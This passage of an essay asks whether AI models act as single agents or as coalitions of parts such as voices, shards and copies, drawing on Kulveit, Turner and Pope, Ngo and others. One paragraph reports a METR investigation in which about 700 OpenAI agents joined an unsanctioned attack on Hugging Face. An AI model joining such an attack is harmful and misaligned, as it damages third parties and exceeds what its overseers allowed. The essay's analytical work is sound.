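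Counting voices is difficult. The judging model did well on transcripts of real debates, where it assigned 82 per cent of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four. But these transcripts had several speakers, and the same method might also find several in a monologue by one indecisive person. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the text comes from a simulated group or from one mind that simulates a group.

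In either case the voices share a single reward, so neither the methodical character nor the exploratory one gains anything if its suggestion wins and the answer is wrong. They disagree about how to reach a shared goal, and this disagreement may help for the same reason that Dulberg's divided agents explored better.

### Many instances as one agent

Instances of a model can work as a group, and the group may itself behave like an agent. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues in *Hierarchical Agency* that no adequate mathematical theory covers agents made of other agents, such as a company with departments or a state with citizens. As a working test, he counts a group as an agent if attributing beliefs and goals to it helps predict its behaviour. This is usually true of a company but not of a crowd in a shopping centre.

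Kulveit wants the theory to describe wholes and parts with the same kind of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract fails this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent and can't join a larger group. The theory should also cover conflict between levels, as when a company makes its employees more loyal and gains power at their expense. Game theory describes players well but treats a coalition as a different kind of thing from a player. Kulveit hopes for a breakthrough like game theory, which came after centuries in which people understood conflict and cooperation only informally.

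Kulveit also applies the idea to a single network. One part of an AI system might track helpfulness and another harmlessness, and the whole might change as these parts interact, especially if the system helps prepare the data for its own further training. A mind can deal with such parts by suppressing some of them or by finding arrangements that suit them all. Kulveit prefers the second approach for his own mind, and wants a theory precise enough to define when a whole treats its parts kindly.

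A reviewer of the essay offered a toy model of when a group has a shared intention. Two agents each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. If both choose heads, we can describe the pair as one agent that wants two heads, because a utility function that gives 1 to that outcome and 0 to the others makes their choice uniquely best. If both toss coins, no utility function over the outcomes makes their choice uniquely best, because tossing is worth the average of the four possible outcomes, which can't be higher than the best of them. Yet each agent alone could have a reason to toss, such as a belief that the other would exploit any definite choice. In that case each is an agent, but the pair is not. The model is extremely simple, as the reviewer says, but it defines exactly what it means for a group to act as one agent.

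METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an unsanctioned attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July. The high number of participants suggests a strong common tendency or effective coordination, but about 500 agents did not join, so it is hard to describe the whole group as one agent with one plan.

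### Where the analogy breaks down

The parts of a network differ most clearly from the genes in a body. A selfish gene can leave more copies of itself than its neighbours do, but a shard can't, because developers copy or delete the whole network. In a typical stage of training, one overall score also determines how every connection changes, so a tendency that reliably lowers the score will usually weaken, even if it once helped to raise it. The interests Ainslie describes are a closer comparison, since they compete for reward within one life and have no descendants.

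A shared score doesn't remove every disagreement among a system's parts. Developers train a model in stages, first to predict text and later to be helpful and harmless, and the stages can reward different habits. Training also acts only on what affects the score. In Bisin and Iantchev's simulated animals, disagreement between modules persisted because it didn't change what the animals did. A network could similarly keep a tendency that rarely mattered in training but might matter a great deal in a new situation.

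Copies of a model seem even better able to cooperate. They have the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so they start with the same dispositions, and they can exchange messages far faster than people can. John and David struggled with their pizza contract because each could hide his preferences and might back out, but a copy can predict another copy fairly well by considering what it would do itself.

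Copies with the same weights can still have different goals. If two home buyers use copies of the same assistant to bid for one flat, the copies work against each other. Even copies with a common task see different information, and on the persona view, different conversations can bring out different characters. Agreement among copies is also weaker evidence than agreement among people. Combining copies removes random errors but not shared ones, as in the experiment with 32 averaged answers.

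The other large difference is that designers can choose the arbiter. Nobody decided how a mouse's brain would settle a contest between hunger and thirst, but a developer can rank a model's principles, give one instance a veto over the others, or limit drift away from the Assistant. However, written rankings changed behaviour only moderately in Liu's experiments, and a router learned in training would be an arbiter that nobody had chosen. Researchers can at least look for such an arbiter by recording all of a network's activity and repeating a choice with one feature altered, which no one can do with a person.

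### Will the parts merge?

The main empirical reason to expect unity is Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models had more consistent preferences. Wentworth and Lorell's contract argument gives a theoretical reason, and it may apply better to copies of a program than to people, since copies face fewer obstacles to a deal. *Broad Picture of Human Values*, an essay about people that describes its overall picture as speculative, accepts shards but argues that a single stable utility function lies beneath them. If that were true of learned values in general, an apparent coalition might actually be one maximizer.

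Turner and Pope's theory suggests the opposite, since different situations keep rewarding different shards. Ngo expects parts to bargain over procedures and remain a coalition. Hägele and colleagues doubt that training easily produces a maximizer at all, though they don't argue for rival parts. A language model generates one step after another, and very few systems of that kind pursue a fixed goal. Small variations accumulate unless something corrects errors along the way. Kim and colleagues add that internal diversity may help a model find correct answers, which is a reason to keep it.

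The evidence so far favours neither prediction strongly. Training that rewards success on long tasks will penalise anything that makes a model work against itself, so some kinds of conflict should become rarer. It need not remove diversity that helps, or differences that appear only in situations the training never covered. The persona essay also raises the possibility that much more training after the first stage could create goals that belong to no character.

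Dickinson's experiment with rats suggests a test. Researchers could take a network that seems to have two goals, train it until one of them no longer brings reward, and watch what happens to the other. If only the behaviour credited to the first goal faded, that would support the claim that the network had separate parts. If the rest of its behaviour changed too, as it did in the models that learned to write insecure code, the network would be better described as having a single character.
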